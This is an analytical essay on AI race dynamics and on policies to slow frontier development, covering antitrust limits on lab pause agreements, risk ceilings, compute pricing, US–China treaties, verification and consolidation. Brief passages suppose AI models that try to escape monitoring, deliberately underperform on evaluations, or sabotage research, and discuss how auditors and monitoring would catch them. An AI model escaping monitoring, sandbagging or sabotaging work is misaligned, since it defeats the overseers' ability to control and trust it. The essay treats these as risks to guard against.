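An agreement among AI developers to slow down could be illegal even if it made everyone safer. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main US law against cartels, forbids agreements that restrain trade. Felstead (2026), in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?*, explains that courts usually weigh an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms, an approach called the rule of reason. But they condemn some kinds of agreement without considering the reasons for them. Agreements among competitors to limit output are a standard example, and a joint pause in developing and releasing products looks much like one.

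Alaga and Schuett described four versions of their scheme, and the legal risk depends largely on which one the labs choose.

| Version | What makes a developer pause | Risk under US law, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary | Public pressure | Low, because each developer decides alone |
| Joint agreement | A promise to the other developers | High, because a court might condemn it outright |
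| Shared auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor that tests everyone's models | Lower, but one firm's failed test still stops another's work |
| Legal duty | A statute | Very low, because obeying a law isn't a conspiracy |

Firm commitments, verification and consequences for cheating make a pause among labs more likely to work, but they are also evidence of an unlawful agreement.

Safety may not be an adequate defence. In 1978 an engineers' association defended its ban on competitive bidding before the US Supreme Court by arguing that price competition would lead to dangerous work. The court rejected the argument because the Sherman Act assumes that competition is good for the public. Felstead thinks judges might be more sympathetic where the danger is catastrophic and falls mostly on outsiders. Even so, a lab's lawyers would have to consider the risk of years of litigation and triple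 damages. Federal officials couldn't remove that risk by promising not to sue, because state attorneys general and private parties could still sue.

European Union law raises a similar problem. Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit technical development. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel emissions beyond the legal minimum. The case shows that the rule covers research as well as prices, though it isn't a close match for an AI safety pause because the carmakers held back a technology that would have benefited the public.

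EU law also exempts a restrictive agreement if it brings technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, goes no further than necessary and leaves substantial competition in place. The Commission used an earlier form of this exemption to approve an agreement among washing machine makers to stop producing their least energy-efficient models. AI developers could argue that a short pause to fix a dangerous model also benefits consumers. An open-ended limit on progress would be harder to justify.

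Joint safety standards usually carry much less legal risk than joint limits on how fast developers work. Developers can generally share safety research, design common tests and report incidents to one another, provided they don't use these contacts to fix prices or coordinate product releases. Under EU guidelines, a standard is least likely to cause legal problems if anyone can take part in setting it and nobody has to follow it, but a voluntary standard also does little to slow a race.

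Altman and Amodei can therefore both be right about antitrust law. Labs don't need an exemption to admit evaluators or improve their tests, as Altman implied, but they may well need one to agree on a maximum pace. The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* reports that Amodei's second step includes a waiver for this purpose. The US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission have opened an inquiry into guidance for collaboration between competitors, and Felstead suggests that the agencies explain when courts should judge a safety pause under the rule of reason.

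### Whether pacing would protect the leaders

Some critics think legal suspicion of these agreements is justified. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei's AI Cartel* argues that pacing would protect Anthropic and other established companies from newcomers, who could less easily afford to comply. It also points to personal ties between Anthropic and METR. One of METR's funders is Open Philanthropy, whose co-founder Holden Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its president.

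Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, makes a related criticism from a different political position. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition can make AI more dangerous, but he notes that Anthropic is winning that competition and doubts that the industry should regulate itself.

The price competition over November's new models gives this objection some support. If labs released models less often, they might have fewer chances to undercut one another. Open-weight developers could lose more than most. Alaga and Schuett say participants shouldn't release frontier models openly, and nobody can withdraw a model that others have already downloaded.

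However, a financial interest in pacing doesn't show that pacing is harmful. In the earlier example with a hazard of 0.75, each firm's expected profits are about 6% higher if both pace than if both race, entirely because they avoid disasters, which also makes the public safer. But Fudenberg and Koh's game has no customers or new entrants, so it can't show whether the public would also pay higher prices or wait too long for useful products.

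The rules could also exempt most newcomers. Alaga and Schuett would apply theirs only to frontier models, so a small company would face compliance costs only once its models were about as capable as the leaders'. An agreement could leave prices and sales of existing models unrestricted, and outsiders could decide when a pause starts and ends. Felstead likewise favours a narrow exception, with conditions that stop companies from using it to disguise ordinary collusion.

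The effect of an agreement also depends on whether it limits the level of capability or the rate of progress. If every company must stay below the same level, those behind can catch up while the leader waits, as the follower does in Fudenberg and Koh's game. Meta's best model was about six months behind Anthropic's in September 2026, so at the frontier's usual pace Meta could catch up in about six months. If every company must improve at the same limited rate, Meta stays behind for as long as the agreement lasts. The critics' objection is much stronger against a limit on the rate of progress, and Amodei's second step, as he words it, is such a limit.

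## Rules that bind every developer, at home and abroad

Companies that agree among themselves to slow down may break competition law, and any company can refuse to join. A statute avoids both problems. How much it reduces racing depends on what it regulates and on what developers in other countries do.

### Rules on practice and rules on speed

Some rules require specific precautions, such as testing a model before release, admitting auditors or reporting accidents. Others limit how fast developers may go. These could, for example, cap the share of computing power used for capability research, the size of a training run, or the risk a company may create each month.

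Suppose a safety test takes a month. In Gan's model of three racing labs, if only one runs the test, it finishes a month later and its expected payoff falls by about 2.5%. If the law makes all three labs run the test, none falls behind the others, so this reason for skipping it disappears. But the labs still have a reason to race, because each can gain about as much from every month it saves elsewhere, perhaps by buying more chips or rushing work that the law doesn't cover.

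Under a binding limit on speed, no lab could get ahead simply by hurrying. The labs would still want to win, so they would have reason to look for loopholes. Such limits also wouldn't make companies care about harm to the public, so lawmakers have to account for that harm when they decide how strict the limits should be.

A few rules are safety precautions that also limit how fast companies can develop new models. For example, Amodei wants a legal waiting period before a company uses a new model to develop the next one, which would set a minimum time between generations.

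### The laws that already apply

Nearly all the law on frontier AI regulates how developers build and handle their models. Since August 2025, the European Union's AI Act has required developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to test them, reduce serious risks, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. These duties apply by default to any model trained with more than 10^25 calculations, but the Act doesn't limit how far beyond that threshold a developer may go.

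The European Commission gained the power to enforce these duties in August 2026. It can fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover (about 11 days' revenue) or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand that a developer withdraw a model from the European market, which could delay a release there but wouldn't stop the developer from training its next model.

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, an amount Anthropic earned about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027, with a 72-hour reporting deadline. Illinois's SB 315 is similar. None of these laws limits how fast a company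 can train new models.

A proposed federal framework would go slightly further by requiring the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) to evaluate models before release. But the Institute for Security and Technology (2026), a policy research group, points out that CAISI could not block a release, and that a developer could go ahead if CAISI missed its deadline. The requirement would therefore hardly slow developers down if CAISI had too few staff to finish evaluations on time.

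OpenAI's *a blueprint for a federal framework* would leave the pace of AI to democratic governments, but argues that these governments first need institutions that can evaluate frontier models and track their progress. That order is reasonable, although it postpones the decision about speed.

### A ceiling on risk

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project set out four ways the US government could limit the speed of every American developer. It recommends starting with the simplest and moving towards those that would work better but are harder to run. It would use either compute minimums or a limit on research models, but not both.

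| Rule | What companies must do | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Temporary pause | Use all their compute to serve customers | Companies can stockpile training data for later |
| Compute minimums | Spend, for example, 70% on customers and 25% on published safety research | Slows progress most while AI is still fairly weak |
| Older models for research | Automate AI research only with models that finished training at least nine months earlier | Auditors must recognise AI research when they see it |
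| Risk ceiling | Keep the estimated risk below a monthly limit | The estimates are a matter of judgment |

The compute minimums would leave about 5% of a company's compute for capability research. Many safety rules are hard to enforce because outsiders can't easily tell safety research from capability research. Under the minimums, auditors would only have to check that the company had published the code and results from the reserved compute, with limited exceptions. A company that used the reserved compute to make its models stronger would pay the whole cost and share the benefit with its rivals, so it would have little reason to cheat.

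AI Futures Project considers the risk ceiling the best of the four if the government can run it well. It would work as follows:

1. The government appoints several independent risk assessors, and each receives the same access to a company's systems as an employee.
2. Each assessor estimates the chance that the company's work will cause an irreversible catastrophe over a specified future period.
3. The government combines the estimates into a weighted average, with the same weights for every company.
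4. The government sets the maximum. A company above it has to reduce its risk, either by slowing down or by working more safely.

The estimates have to cover future risks because a catastrophe could be irreversible. They also have to cover how a company operates, not just its current model. An assessor might ask what the company will do if a training run produces a more capable model than expected, or who has the authority to switch off a model that tries to escape monitoring.

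The worked example limits each of three companies to a risk of catastrophe of roughly 1% a month. Over 18 months, that adds up to a cumulative hazard of 0.54, or about a 42% chance of catastrophe, close to the 40% that AI Futures Project thinks achievable. But the rule is meant to lengthen this period. Over 30 months, the same limit would allow a 59% chance of catastrophe, and keeping the total to 40% would require a limit of about 0.6% a month for each company. A monthly limit therefore needs a limit on total risk as well, or it permits more risk the longer development takes.

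Even a risk limit of 1% a month is very permissive. AI Futures Project notes that American aviation rules allow a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour. A 1% monthly risk is about 14,000 times as high per hour, and this kind of AI accident could disempower or kill everyone.

Detecting breaches would depend mainly on people inside the companies. Auditors would read internal records, run their own tests and check what each model was doing. If a company trained a model to perform badly on purpose, auditors could retrain it on research tasks to reveal its real ability, and use other AI systems to search the company's work for evidence of the deception. For the compute minimums, AI Futures Project thinks interviews with protected whistleblowers might be enough if the penalties were harsh, though it would prefer to have auditors too.

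A breach of the risk ceiling would be harder to prove than a breach of a compute minimum. Whether a company used 70% of its compute on customers has a definite answer, but competent assessors could disagree about whether its risk was 0.8% or 1.2%, and companies would press them for the lower figure. A hostile government could also use the estimates to punish a company it disliked. AI Futures Project acknowledges both problems, and adds that assessors who look only at the coming months might undervalue safety research that takes years to produce results.

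The risk ceiling rewards any step that makes development safer. A company that catches its model sabotaging research could withdraw the model, install better monitoring and then continue development, whereas a compute minimum would give it no extra reason to stop using the model. The ceiling therefore gives companies a commercial reason to make the internal reforms that competition otherwise discourages.

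### What the price of computing power can do

A government can also influence a race by changing the price of compute, which doesn't require assessing anyone's safety. A tax would raise the price for everyone, while a subsidy could lower it for a chosen company. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. In the model, better performance raises a developer's chance of winning, and a disaster hurts every developer.

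Whether dearer compute makes the race safer depends on three numbers. The first two, α and β, measure how quickly more compute improves safety and performance. The third, θ, measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance rises. For identical developers, a higher price increases safety if, and only if:

θ > α/β

This is because developers respond to a higher price by buying less compute for both purposes. Suppose α and β are both 0.5, the chance of a safe outcome is 80%, and developers halve both kinds of spending. If θ is 1.5, the systems become so much easier to control that the chance of safety rises to about 83%, even with half the safety work. If θ is 0.5, the loss of safety work outweighs the gain in control, and the chance falls to about 77%. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI, so a government can't use the model to decide whether to tax compute. But the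 model does show that making AI development more expensive doesn't always make it safer.

The subsidies in the model are discounts on compute for one developer, which can spend the savings on performance or safety. A very large discount makes the race almost perfectly safe, because the other developers can no longer compete and the favoured one can turn to safety. A small discount can make the race more dangerous by helping the favoured developer go faster. The result for large discounts depends on the assumption that developers want performance only to win. A company that valued powerful AI for its own sake might keep pursuing performance after its rivals had given up.

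Jensen and colleagues find that a government is reliably right to help the more careful developer only when the winner alone can cause a disaster and one developer thinks safety is far harder to achieve than the other does. If their beliefs differ only modestly, this help can backfire. When the developers differ instead in how much they fear a disaster, it is often better to help the less fearful one. That developer then feels less pressure to cut corners, while the more fearful one won't cut many corners even when it is behind.

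These results come from solving the model at many sample points, so they are patterns rather than proofs. The model also doesn't cover the most obvious policy, a discount only for companies that do a certain amount of safety work. Jensen and colleagues leave that to later research.

### When rivals abroad carry on

An American law doesn't bind Moonshot, Alibaba or DeepSeek, whose best models were about four to six months behind the frontier in September 2026. AI Futures Project estimates the American lead at four to eight months, but thinks China would need about a year to catch up if American companies stopped. Catching up would take longer than the current lead suggests because part of China's progress comes from American work.

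Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, divides a follower's progress into its own research and diffusion, meaning what it learns from the leader by reading published work, stealing secrets or training on the outputs of the leader's models. Diffusion is fast when the leader is far ahead and slows to nothing as the follower catches up. A follower six months behind can therefore take 12 months to catch a leader that has stopped. In Gan's main case, diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress at the start. He calculates that share from AI Futures Project's estimates, so it doesn't independently confirm them.

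The next table shows what the leading country could achieve alone while the follower raced. Every policy starts when AI can automate the engineering in AI research. The middle column applies if the danger ends everywhere once one country finishes, for instance because it uses its AI to prevent accidents elsewhere. The last column applies if the other country carries on and can still cause a catastrophe.

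| The leader's policy | Chance of catastrophe if the first to finish ends the danger | Chance if both countries finish |
|---|---|---|
| Full speed | 80% | 99% |
| Pause for 12 months and do safety research | 29% | 94% |
| 5% of compute for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Only older models for AI research | 87% | 97% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |

The risk ceiling, AI Futures Project's favourite, does worst. It would lower the risk from the leader's own AI from 75% to 65% if there were no rival. The rule is attractive domestically because it slows development most in the late stages, when AI is most dangerous. But that slowdown also lets a foreign follower catch up, with a highly capable system developed less carefully. The follower's contribution to the risk of catastrophe rises from 13 percentage points to 47.

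This is a serious warning about the design of a national rule, but it isn't a fair test of the whole proposal. In Gan's version, the ceiling slows a company down and moves compute into safety research, but it doesn't lead the company to choose safer designs, which is the ceiling's main purpose. AI Futures Project would also relax the limit if China sped up, while Gan's follower races no matter what the leader does. The table's last column is more worrying, since no national policy in it brings the risk below 86%.

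In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) argue that China does not yet appear determined to reach superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. They say an American sprint could provoke China into racing, and might end with China ahead, a war, or AI that neither country controls. If they are right, the United States would give up less by holding back than Gan's figures suggest, and China might even adopt similar rules.

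Better security would give the leader more time either way. If the leader halved the rate of diffusion, the follower would need 14.9 months to catch up instead of 12. If the leader then paused for as long as its lead allowed, the chance of catastrophe would be 18% instead of 29%, again assuming that the first to finish ends the danger. Protecting models from theft, which looks like an ordinary internal reform, could therefore make a national slowdown considerably more useful.

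### Racing at an expected loss

The usual reason for optimism about two great powers is that neither wants a catastrophe. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models a situation in which that isn't enough. Two states are close to deploying an AI that would give the first to use it a decisive advantage. Deployment costs I, and the AI is worth V to the winner. It works safely with probability π. Otherwise there is a disaster that costs each state D, no matter which of them caused it. The expected payoffs are:

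first to deploy: πV − (1 − π)D − I

second: −(1 − π)D

Suppose the AI is worth 50, costs 10 to deploy and has an 80% chance of working safely, and a disaster would cost each state 200. The first state to deploy can expect 40 − 40 − 10, a loss of 10, while the second can expect a loss of 40. So each state would rather deploy first than second, even though it expects a loss either way.

The expected cost of disaster, 40, is the same in both lines, so it doesn't affect the choice between them. However bad the disaster, a state prefers to go first whenever V is above I/π, which is 12.5 in this example. But deployment is worth its cost and risk to that state only if V is above 62.5. Between these values, states race at a loss, and Tan calls this range the "suicide region". If a disaster would cost 300 instead of 200, the range widens, because the upper limit rises to 87.5 while the lower one stays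 at 12.5.

Distrust increases the incentive to race. Suppose each state thinks its own AI is 80% likely to be safe but its rival's is only 60% likely to be. Coming second then means an expected loss of 80, and the advantage of going first grows from 30 to 70. A state that fears disaster and trusts only itself therefore has the strongest reason to hurry. The same may be true of a well-intentioned lab that believes its rivals are careless.

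This argument depends on the assumption that if one state waits, the other will deploy. If both could hold back, each would get 0 instead of losing 10. Tan mentions a study by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at the research organisation RAND, in which mutual restraint is stable once the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. He replies that their study describes the choice before a race begins, while his model describes the last stage of the race. They can both be right, and the United States and China may still be at the earlier stage, since neither has an AI that would settle the contest and each can see roughly what the other has released. Tan's model is better read as a reason to reach an agreement early than as proof that none is possible.

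Tan also predicts that a limited disaster would not slow the race unless it changed the payoffs. The training pauses of August 2026 are mixed evidence for this prediction. They followed incidents at OpenAI and Anthropic, but they lasted only weeks, and the companies that paused could lose a little time without losing everything.

Tan proposes either penalising unsafe deployment or sharing the prize. In the example, a penalty of 400, twice the damage to one state, would stop either state from deploying until deployment was worthwhile for the two combined. Guaranteeing the loser about 44% of the prize would have the same effect. Tan concedes that no company or state could put up twice the cost of a global catastrophe as a deposit. Sharing is also difficult between states, because the winner is assumed to have overwhelming power and the loser would need some reason to believe that the winner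 would still honour the deal.

### What the two governments might agree on

The United States and China have started to talk about AI. After President Trump met President Xi Jinping in September 2026, Washington announced a channel for discussing AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", Axios reported. Beijing called the dialogue the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue". The two sides planned another exchange by November. The announcements set no limit on how fast either country could develop AI. In August the Institute for Progress, an American think tank, had recommended using talks with China to draft joint guidelines on rapid gains in capability and to prepare ways of checking them. The incident channel could help with the guidelines, but verification needs technical work that has to start well before a treaty.

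Gan's figures show why an agreement would be worthwhile. A 12-month pause by both countries leaves a 27% chance of catastrophe, only slightly lower than the 29% from a pause by the leader alone. But two countries pausing together can safely go beyond 12 months, which the leader can't do alone, and a joint pause of 24 months leaves a 7% chance. This again assumes that the danger ends when the first country finishes. If the other country carries on with its weaker safety research, the chance is 79%, so a treaty would also need to cover what happens after the pause.

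States could offer technology in return for restraint. In the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states with nuclear weapons offered help with civilian nuclear power to states that promised not to build a bomb. According to Jensen and colleagues, Stafford and Trager similarly found that the leader in a risky technology race has reason to share some of its technology with a follower that agrees to leave the race, provided the follower isn't too close behind. The United States and China may already be too close. Nuclear fuel for a power station is also easier to separate from a weapon than a useful AI model is from a dangerous one.

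Safety research may be the best thing to share, because it makes the follower less dangerous without necessarily making it faster. When both countries finish development in Gan's model, a 12-month pause by the leader leaves a 94% chance of catastrophe. If the follower also adopts half of the leader's safety progress, the chance falls to 47%. No other national policy change in his tables lowers the risk as much in that harder case, and the leader could share its safety research without a treaty.

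The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that has warned about superintelligence for two decades, published a much stricter draft treaty in November 2025. Under it, a coalition led by the United States and China would ban training runs above 10^24 calculations, about a twentieth of what Epoch AI estimates OpenAI used to train GPT-4, and monitor those above 10^22. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s would have to be in a monitored facility. People could keep using existing AI models.

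A limit on calculations is much easier to check than a limit on risk. But better methods let developers do more with the same number of calculations, so the draft treaty also bans research that would bring superintelligence closer. This ban would be far harder to enforce, because people can come up with better methods without a data centre or much electricity. The treaty would also require the leading companies to stop frontier development altogether, which makes it the proposal least compatible with their current business. Its supporters think the danger justifies that, but governments that put the danger at a few per cent probably won't agree.

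### Deterrence by sabotage

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of restraint that needs no treaty in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt used to run Google, and Wang then led the data company Scale AI. They argue that a state will act to stop a rival from building an AI that could dominate it. The state can spy on the project, corrupt a training run with a cyberattack or, as a last resort, bomb the data centre. If each side knows this, neither gains by racing to build superintelligence. The paper calls the result Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction.

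In Tan's account, states race because waiting gives them no protection from a rival's AI. A state that can disable its rival's project has a third choice besides deploying first and coming second, so waiting becomes less dangerous. Threatening to do so also requires no trust between the two states, only the belief that the other side can and will carry out the threat.

An AI project does not cross an obvious line between ordinary progress and a bid for dominance, the way a missile launch clearly marks an attack. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI, unlike aircraft or missiles, is hard to count, so two governments may reach different conclusions about who is ahead. Each might also enter a crisis overconfident because it has secretly compromised the other's systems. A state that struck too early could start a war over a training run that posed no threat, and a late strike would achieve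 nothing, particularly if the trained model had already been copied elsewhere.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang suggest reducing these dangers by making the steps of escalation clear, building data centres away from cities and allowing some inspection. These measures would make sabotage less likely to lead to war, but they require the rivals to cooperate. The threat of sabotage probably works better as a backup to an agreement than as a substitute for one, because the threat and the agreement both depend on noticing a secret project in time.

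### Checking a pause, and the time left to react

Inspectors can best check the physical parts of AI development. Frontier training needs many specialised chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. Under Plan A, the AI Futures Project's scenario for an international agreement, the United States and China declare their chips, inspectors count them and audit the data centres, and training takes place only in audited facilities. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes the aim as delaying superintelligence until 2040.

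Verifying what the chips are doing is harder. AI Futures Project suggests devices that monitor the traffic on a data centre's network, and modifications that let chips run existing models but not train new ones. Software checks could be enough for a company, which is unlikely to tamper with the hardware in its own buildings. A government might tamper with it, interfere with the equipment before it is installed, or keep "dark compute", chips that it never declared. Neither the devices nor the modifications are ready for use against a determined state, which is a good reason to develop them before they are needed.

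Monitoring doesn't have to be perfect to deter cheating. In Gan's example, each country gets 2.5 if both keep to the pause and 1.0 if both race. A country that secretly resumes development gets 3.2 if the other doesn't respond in time, but both get 1.0 if the other catches it in time and restarts. If the probability of being caught in time is p, cheating yields 3.2 − 2.2p on average, which is no better than keeping to the pause once p reaches 32%. At that level of monitoring, a country that cheated anyway would succeed about two times in three, so governments might well want a higher chance of detection.

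The longer the pause lasts, the less time inspectors have to catch a cheat. Even if neither country improves its AI, both keep adding chips, so a follower that starts cheating later has more computing power and closes the same gap sooner. Faster detection costs more, and in the example, each country gains 1.5 from cooperating and won't pay more than that for monitoring.

| Months into the pause | Months a cheating follower needs to catch up | Cost of enough monitoring, per country | Can the pause last? |
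|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 | 0.86 | Yes |
| 12 | 8.6 | 1.20 | Yes |
| 18 | 7.1 | 1.46 | Yes |
| 24 | 5.7 | 1.80 | No |

The agreement stops being worthwhile after 18.9 months, but Plan A's pause lasts five years. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement could last at least 31.8 months, and if it cost twice as much, the agreement couldn't begin. If a country needed two months to restart its own programme after discovering a breach, the limit would fall to 10.9 months. A verified promise by both countries to do equally good safety research would extend the limit to 25.5 months by making cooperation more valuable.

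Gan chose the payoffs and the cost of monitoring for illustration, so the 18.9-month figure isn't a forecast. He also assumes that overtaking the paused leader is a victory in itself. In his main case, a leader that failed to notice cheating for three years would still reach the end of the takeoff period first after restarting. If only finishing first mattered, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The more dependable conclusion is that inspections fast enough at the start of a pause may be too slow two years later.

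The threat to restart the race also has to be believable. With the payoffs above, a country that discovers cheating does better by racing than by waiting. But if a race carries the 80% chance of catastrophe in Gan's scenario, the country would rather stay paused and accept second place, and its rival knows this. The threat becomes credible only after about six months of safety research have made racing less deadly, and by month 10.4 monitoring has become too expensive. So an extremely dangerous race can be harder to prevent by agreement than a moderately dangerous one, at least if the only punishment for cheating is resuming the race.

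The obvious remedy is to limit the supply of chips as well as their use. In Gan's equations, the follower's catch-up time falls only because computing power grows, so freezing the supply would stop it from falling further. A freeze would also reduce the danger of chips piling up during a pause, which AI Futures Project warns could cause a very rapid takeoff if the agreement collapsed. The group proposes "mutually assured compute destruction" for that reason. However, the same chips serve customers, so a freeze would also limit ordinary AI business and make the treaty harder for both governments to accept.

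How long a pause could last also depends on how China has kept up. If diffusion supplies 81% of the follower's progress, the example allows 18.9 months. If it supplies 41%, the follower catches up faster and the limit is 2.5 months. If the follower relies entirely on its own research, the agreement can't start without cheaper monitoring. Nobody outside the Chinese labs knows the true share, and a government negotiating a pause would want a good estimate before deciding how many inspectors to ask for.

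## Reducing the number of developers or sharing one frontier

Agreements and common rules leave every competitor in place and try to restrain them all. Consolidation reduces the number of separate developers. A duty to publish all capability research would keep developers separate but leave none of them with a lead to protect. In theory, either consolidation or mandatory publication could end a race without making anyone less ambitious.

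### What an extra developer does to the risk

Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of mental work at least as well as people. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of finishing first, while safety work makes a catastrophe less likely but delays the finish. When more firms share the same total resources, each puts a larger share into speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

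In an example with invented numbers, a single firm with 100 units of resources might put 40 into speed and 60 into safety, while four firms with 25 units each might each put 20 into speed and 5 into safety. The four firms together would spend 80 on speed, twice as much as the single firm, and whichever firm wins would have spent only 5 on making its own AGI safe.

The model also has a critical number of firms, below which each firm expects to gain from achieving AGI. Above that number, each expects AGI to do it more harm than good but races anyway, because a catastrophe would hurt it whether or not it took part. Dziuda, who teaches at the policy school UChicago Harris, says in an article from the school (2026) that firms "may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins". Tan's two states race at a loss for much the same reason.

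Extra chips and staff always bring AGI sooner in this model, but their effect on safety depends on whether the number of firms exceeds the critical number. They make AGI more dangerous in a crowded field but can make it safer in a small one, because each firm can then invest in both speed and safety. A restriction on computing power that improved safety in a crowded industry could therefore reduce it after mergers. Dziuda suggests limiting the number of competitors and then supporting those that remain.

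In Gan's model, too, more labs make the race more dangerous. According to *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, each added lab leads the others to take into account less of the danger they create, and gives them one more rival to take the prize from. With two labs, each will wait another month if the delay cuts the cumulative hazard by at least 5.0%. The required cut is 8.3% with three labs and 10.6% with four. The share of compute that goes to capability research rises from 11% with two labs to 50% with three and 95% with four. The model caps this share at 95%, so a fifth lab does not change it.

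These figures come from the main version of Gan's model, which divides a fixed amount of danger among the labs to isolate the effect on incentives. This is an odd way to describe accidents, since two labs that each train a dangerous model create two chances for a model to escape. In his alternative version, each lab adds its own fixed amount of danger, and takes into account the same fraction of the danger it creates no matter how many rivals it has. A head start is worth most to a lab when three are competing, so each lab slows down a little as more join, but the total danger still grows because more labs are adding to it.

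Polborn (2025), in *Competitive development of dangerous technologies*, came close to the opposite conclusion a year before his paper with Bueno de Mesquita and Dziuda. In his model, each developer decides how tightly to restrict its AI. Looser restrictions make the AI more powerful and more likely to win, but if any developer passes an unknown limit, all of them suffer a catastrophe. Extra rivals make recklessness less rewarding, because a developer improves its chance of winning by less when it loosens restrictions, while the catastrophe remains nearly as bad for it. In one of Polborn's examples, a developer that makes its AI 1% more powerful than the others raises its chance of winning from 50% to 57% against one rival, but only from 20% to 25% against four.

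The table compares the chance of catastrophe in the three cases.

| Racing developers | Gan: fixed total danger | Gan: each lab adds its own danger | Polborn's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6% | 4% | 0% |
| 2 | 53% | 56% | 42% |
| 3 | 75% | 75% | 40% |
| 4 | 81% | 83% | 39% |
| 5 | 81% | 87% | 38% |

Most of the third column is calculated from Gan's equations, since he reports only that the risk rises with each additional lab. The last column uses Polborn's full condition for an equilibrium and assumes that the gain from winning is a tenth of the loss from a catastrophe. His simpler formula gives a steeper fall, to 32% with five developers, but it accounts only for tiny increases in recklessness. With three or more developers in this example, a developer would benefit from a larger increase.

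In every column, the largest step by far is from one developer to two. Beyond two, the models give different results. In Gan's second version, which is probably the closest to how AI accidents would happen, each lab that closes makes the world safer. But in his main version, eight labs would keep going at full speed until mergers had reduced them to three, so one merger between leading companies might achieve very little.

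Polborn's model also suggests that it matters which developer leaves, because how careful the group can be depends only on the developer that most wants to win. Removing a cautious lab would not make the group more careful, and neither would reforming every lab except the most reckless.

Having fewer developers might also make it easier to maintain the kind of mutual restraint that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* describes between two firms.

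None of these models describes a merger exactly, because merged labs keep their chips. Under Gan's equations, three labs that pooled their compute and still put half of it into capability research would finish the takeoff period in about 12.5 months instead of 18. A merged lab might move that fast if it feared a foreign rival, but without rivals it would have no reason to.

### Mergers and OpenAI's promise to stop competing

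A merger needs the consent of both companies' boards and shareholders, and competition authorities in several countries could block it. Anthropic and OpenAI together would be worth well over $2 trillion. At Anthropic, the founders' special share would probably decide the vote.

The closest thing to an attempt came in November 2023. After OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, it asked Dario Amodei whether he would become chief executive and merge Anthropic with OpenAI, according to press reports at the time. Amodei declined.

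Smaller consolidations have gone through. In April 2023 Google combined DeepMind with its other main AI lab, Google Brain, and said this would speed up its progress. Google already owned both, so it needed no outside approval. In March 2024 Microsoft hired most of the staff of Inflection, a start-up that had been training its own large models, and paid it about $650 million, largely to license its technology. Inflection then turned to selling AI services to businesses. Each consolidation removed a separate developer, but the same people kept working at a larger company that wanted to compete harder. Firms that merge for commercial reasons are unlikely to slow down afterwards unless hardly any rivals remain.

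OpenAI's 2018 charter promises that if a safety-conscious project that shares its values comes close to building AGI first, OpenAI will stop competing with it and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

In theory, this reform targets the right problem. In Armstrong and colleagues' model, a leader can take every precaution and still win if its follower would rather help it than beat it. But the follower's promise to help has to be believable in advance, or the leader will keep hurrying in case the follower competes.

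OpenAI would decide for itself whether a rival was careful enough and close enough to success to deserve its help. A company would find it hard to make that judgment against its own interest, and former staff describe people at the leading labs as distrustful of one another. The charter's two-year trigger also doesn't settle which company should stop if both are within two years of success. If either Anthropic or OpenAI were that close, the other almost certainly would be too, since they were less than a month apart on Epoch AI's index in September 2026. OpenAI's investors, whose profits are no longer capped, would also have to accept the company giving up the returns they invested for.

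OpenAI has not announced that it has ever acted on the promise, and no other leading lab appears to have made one like it.

### Joint ventures and state projects

Developers could also build their most advanced models together and compete only in the products they make from them. Companies would decide whether to join, and US law treats this more leniently than an agreement simply to slow down. Gan notes that Justice Department guidance calls for judging qualifying research ventures on their overall effects. The commercial obstacle is larger than the legal one, because the leading labs would have to give their best methods to companies trying to overtake them.

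Other industries have pooled part of their research. In 1987, 14 American chipmakers founded SEMATECH, and the US government paid about half its costs. The companies developed manufacturing methods together and went on competing to sell chips. But they cooperated to catch up with Japan, so SEMATECH was itself a means of competing. The closest body in AI is the Frontier Model Forum, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded in 2023. Its members share work on safety but build their models separately. A joint venture would end the race among its members only if they gave up their own frontier research, and nobody has proposed terms on which the leading developers would do that.

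A government could compel developers to consolidate. Forethought's 2024 research note *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* examines the case for a single project in the United States and its allies. The US government could merge the existing projects or close all but the leader, and either step might amount to nationalising the survivor. The president and Congress would have to agree, and the owners of companies worth trillions of dollars would demand compensation.

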